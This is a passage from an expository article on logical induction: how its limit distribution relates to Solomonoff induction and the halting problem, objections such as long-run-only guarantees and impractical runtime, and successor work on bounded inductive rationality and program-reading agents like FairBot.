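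If a program never halts and the axioms cannot prove it, P∞ still gives positive probability to "this program halts". That probability comes from worlds in which the program halts only after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary number. P∞ gives a total probability of zero to the worlds in which all halting statements have their true values. If that total were positive, an algorithm with a halting oracle could take majority votes as in the argument above, since P∞ is limit computable. It would then correctly label every sentence that follows from the axioms together with the full list of programs that never halt. No such algorithm exists, because the earlier argument about labels also applies to programs that use a halting oracle.

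So a logical inductor can give weight to the statement that the box is always right, but it gives none to that statement combined with the complete list of answers it actually implies. The believer in Dai's story was in a similar position, trusting the box but unable to say what it would answer. The result is weaker than Dai might want, because the theorem leaves open whether a long run of correct answers would make the inductor more confident in the box.

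#### What the limit hides

P∞ dominates M, but it is no more usable because it is not computable either. Each day's prices are computable, but P∞ is their limit, and no algorithm can tell how close they are to it. Using the price on day n to forecast bit n gives a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence on which that predictor never learns. Putnam's theorem therefore still applies to logical inductors, which dominate M only in the limit.

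The definition of M includes no standard for judging its early approximations. The logical induction criterion does constrain the computable prices before the limit, because they have to pick up patterns that fast traders could otherwise exploit.

| | M | A logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns probabilities to | Strings of data | Sentences, including sentences about data |
| Treats as known | What every program prints | The theorems proved so far |
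| At a finite stage | Lower bounds on the probabilities | Prices from a sequence that no fast trader exploits |
| In the limit | A semimeasure | A coherent probability distribution |
| Gives positive weight to | Every law that an algorithm can approximate from below | Also every consistent theory that a program can list |

The two gaps in Solomonoff induction are therefore connected. M excludes a halting oracle partly because it scores each hypothesis by its consequences, which a program must be able to produce. A reasoner that can be unsure what its hypotheses imply can include many hypotheses that describe uncomputable sources. But including them does not make uncomputable data easier to predict. On the digits of Ω, dominance guarantees only that P∞ does at least about as well as M.

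The form of the experts also matters. Unlike a program in M's mixture, a trader can buy both φ and "not φ" when their prices add up to 0.9, and make 0.1 whatever φ means. Kosoy's forecaster for incomplete models relies on the same idea. *Logical Induction* also suggests letting some symbols stand for the bits of a camera's image and others for mathematical claims, so that one market would learn about both, but it leaves the details to later work.

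### Objections to logical induction

The guarantees hold only in the long run. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to zero, because the traders can gain only a limited amount from one bad day. The criterion therefore does not constrain the price of any particular statement on any particular day. It explains why 10% is the right price for digits of π in general, but not why someone with one day to think should give 10% to each possible value of the googolth digit.

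No algorithm can calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to approach 1. Suppose one could give, for any sentence and any margin ε, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above 1 − ε if the sentence were a theorem. We could then test any sentence by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a later day on which the price was too low for some ε. One of the searches would always succeed, so we could decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, which no algorithm can do.

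Solomonoff's theorem limits M's total error in terms of the complexity of the source, but the main theorems about logical inductors give no comparable bound. Neither Solomonoff's theorem nor these theorems give the times at which errors will occur. Some of this limitation is unavoidable, because the argument about waiting times applies to any computable prices that approach 1 for the theorems and stay away from 1 for everything else.

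*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticizes logical induction for setting no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do, and for giving no useful estimate of how much computation such a reasoner needs for a given task. Predicting how a real system will perform would require both.

The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. To check one set of prices for 100 sentences, it may have to consider 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of true and false, and it may have to check a great many sets. *Logical Induction* argues that the algorithm should be compared with Solomonoff induction, which has been useful as theory although nobody can run it. Practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors use the same basic idea as Solomonoff's mixture. Restricting the traders to, say, linear time would make the market faster but less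 capable. The paper leaves open whether a small market of this sort would work well in practice.

Another complaint is that a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true universal statements. For any computable length of time, it comes to assign a high probability to the claim that a search of that length will find no contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, but its probability that the axioms are consistent stays strictly between 0 and 1. Sawin and Demski's result forces a choice, since certainty about every such truth would push the probabilities of some other truths arbitrarily low.

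The last objection is that an agent needs more than probabilities. It has to decide what to think about, but the algorithm can't be told to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. It also has to consider what would happen if it acted differently. For an agent that is a deterministic program, this means asking what would follow if the program printed something it does not print, which is logically impossible. The market's early prices may give sensible answers to such questions, since they are set before the theorem prover has ruled anything out. But the limiting probability of the impossible case is zero, and *Logical Induction* does not guarantee that probabilities conditional on it are reasonable.

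### Successor theories

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar approach directly to choices. The paper is motivated by the fact that logical omniscience leads to contradictions when an agent's environment contains a description of the agent, as it does when other players try to predict the agent. A hypothesis in this theory is a fast algorithm that makes promises about rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards.

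For example, suppose that in every round an agent can take a guaranteed 0.05 or a ticket that pays 1 if some distant digit of π is a 7, and that it learns each ticket's payoff after choosing it. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts an average payoff of at least 0.09. The tickets pay about 0.1 on average, so the prediction holds, and an agent that follows the hypothesis does better than one that takes the 0.05. AIXItl would take the 0.05 every time, because it needs a proof before it will count on a reward. Here the agent can rely on a hypothesis with a good record instead. But that record has to come from repeated choices with visible results, so a single bet on the googolth digit remains a problem.

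Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a *folk theorem*, a type of game theory result about the many outcomes that repeated play can sustain. Their theorem describes which strategies such agents can converge to when they play against each other. These agents do not need an uncomputable device, unlike the players who share a reflective oracle.

Logical induction may also help programs that can read each other's code. FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that this test is all or nothing, since FairBot either finds a proof within its budget or does not. A logical inductor's price for "my opponent cooperates" would let an agent have intermediate confidence while it searches for a proof.

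In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine how much of the older ambition of a computable inductive logic can be achieved. They show that two requirements conflict: the language should be rich enough for arithmetic, so that it can express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be computable. Several natural proposals produce probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define, and so no algorithm can compute. For example, a prior that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and meets the Gaifman condition gives probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can define those. The most natural weaker logic that they find has probabilities that arithmetic can define but that are still not computable. The same is true of P∞, which is limit computable but not computable. Logical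 induction keeps its daily prices computable by allowing them to be incoherent on every day before the limit.
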